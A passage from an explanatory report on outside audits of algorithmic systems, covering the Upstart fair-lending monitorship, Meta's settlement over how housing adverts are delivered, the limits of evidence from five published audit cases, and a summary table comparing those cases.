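| Approval ratio for Black applicants | Better | At least 0.90 |
| Change in number of loans accepted | +3.7% | +10.5% |
| Change in lenders' expected profit | −3.6% | −12.2% |

The last two rows assume that Upstart's existing model predicts every loan correctly, which the monitor knew was false. If the model underestimated how well rejected applicants would repay, as the monitor's tests suggested, the loss of profit would be smaller.

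Upstart and the monitor disagreed about whether an extra 4.8 points of error mattered. Developers test such a model on one batch of past loans after training it on the rest, then repeat this with other batches. For example, the existing model might have errors of 980, 990, 1,000, 1,010 and 1,020 on five batches, and the fairer model might do 5 points worse on each.

Upstart would compare the two models batch by batch. In this example, the fairer model has a higher error in every batch, so it is reliably less accurate. The monitor would look at how much the existing model's average error could vary by chance. That average is 1,000, with a standard error of about 7, so the fairer model's 1,005 falls within the range of 993 to 1,007. The monitor argued that if the company was content to use a model whose error might turn out to be 1,005, it couldn't easily call another model with that error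 inadequate.

Both calculations are correct. Upstart's is the better way to tell which model is more accurate, but it doesn't show whether the difference is large enough to matter. The monitor's range also has a weakness, because it narrows as more testing is done. With five batches of real data it was 10 points either way, and with 15 it would have been closer to 5. Model 2 would have passed with either range, but only barely with the narrower one.

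The monitor also checked whether such differences persist over time. It trained a simplified version of the existing model and a fairer alternative on older loans. The alternative was 8.9 points worse on loans from the same period but only 0.4 points worse on loans from early 2019. This supports the monitor's view that small differences in testing may disappear in use. But the monitor interpreted the result cautiously, because some information from the later loans had influenced which inputs the alternative left out.

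The monitor would probably have recommended Model 2, but Upstart updated its model before the analysis was finished. The monitor instead recommended that Upstart apply the same method to future versions. The final report, Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2024), records that Upstart accepted nearly everything except the standard for judging a fairer model's accuracy. Upstart said its lenders and investors were highly sensitive to accuracy. The monitor replied that the existing model had been tuned to do well on that measure, so alternatives would usually score slightly worse, and a company that insisted on equal accuracy would rarely if ever adopt one.

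Upstart did make other changes. Before the tests began, it stopped grouping colleges by their students' average admission-test scores, and it adjusted the figures so that colleges serving mainly one minority weren't at a disadvantage on average. It later adopted the 0.90 threshold and improved the tests it runs before each update. It also developed its own method for finding fairer models, which it said could substantially reduce the gaps. The monitor didn't verify that claim, so the four public reports don't show whether Black applicants now do better.

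Even with this much access, the monitor couldn't rule out that the model was using stand-ins for race or sex. It found no single input acting as one, but its method couldn't detect combinations of inputs that might serve the same purpose.

### Targets for who sees a housing advert

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, settled a housing discrimination case with the US Justice Department in June 2022. Advertisers choose an audience, but Meta's software decides who in that audience sees the advert. The department alleged that this software, along with some of Meta's tools for choosing audiences, discriminated by race, sex and other characteristics.

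Meta agreed to withdraw a tool that found people similar to an advertiser's existing customers, and to build the Variance Reduction System. Once enough people have seen a housing advert, the system compares them with everyone in the chosen audience. If women make up half the audience but 62% of the people who have seen the advert, the system adjusts delivery to narrow the 12-point gap. Meta doesn't ask users their race, so the system relies on estimates of it.

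In January 2023 the department announced the targets. By the end of that year, Meta had to keep the gap to 10% or less on 91.7% of the housing adverts covered for sex, and on 81.0% for race or ethnicity. Guidehouse, a consulting firm, was to verify the figures. Meta had to give Guidehouse the information it needed, and a federal court could settle disputes about what that included.

Both sides agreed in advance what would count as success, a question the Upstart monitorship could not resolve, and a court could enforce the terms. But the targets measure only outcomes, so Guidehouse could confirm that a gap had narrowed without anyone explaining why the software had favoured one group. The targets are also measured against the audience the advertiser chose, so an advert could meet them even if that audience left people out.

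### What these cases can't show

Readers can't estimate how often outside audits succeed from five published cases. If outsiders attempted 100 audits and only the five that uncovered a serious fault were published, the record would show five successes out of five. Lighthouse Reports notes that public agencies and companies may avoid commissioning audits for fear of bad publicity, and Relman Colfax suspects that many other companies would have refused to share what Upstart did. Some systems have had no such audit. France's social security agency told Lighthouse Reports that it had never checked its fraud model for bias (*Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*).

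The cases are also weak evidence that audits cause change. Rotterdam stopped using its model before the journalists obtained it, Epic gave its own reasons for adopting a new definition, Upstart made some of its clearest changes before the monitor ran any tests, and Meta was facing a lawsuit. None of the five systems was a language model. Most of the faults were differences between groups or poor predictions, which outsiders can measure with the right records. A fault that appears only in rare circumstances would have been much harder to find with the same methods.

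| Case | Outsiders' access | What they could explain | What changed | Who checked the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health-risk score | Scores, medical records and knowledge of the label | Black patients scored too low because the software predicted costs | A new label cut measured bias by 84% in a test | The vendor, working with the researchers, on past data |
| Epic sepsis model | Scores and their own hospital's records | Epic's definition of sepsis flattered the model; doctors' suspicions probably affected scores | A new version with a new definition and local training | Researchers at four health systems |
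| Rotterdam fraud model | The model file, code and training data, without outcomes | How far each input raised or lowered scores | The city had already suspended the model | The city didn't share its replacement with the journalists |
| Upstart lending model | Data and the ability to train new versions | Which versions would narrow the gap, and at what cost | More testing, but no agreement on when to adopt a fairer model | The monitor, but not Upstart's claim that it could reduce gaps |
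| Meta housing adverts | Information needed to verify the targets | The size of the gaps, but not their cause | One tool withdrawn and a system added to narrow gaps | Guidehouse, under a court-supervised settlement |
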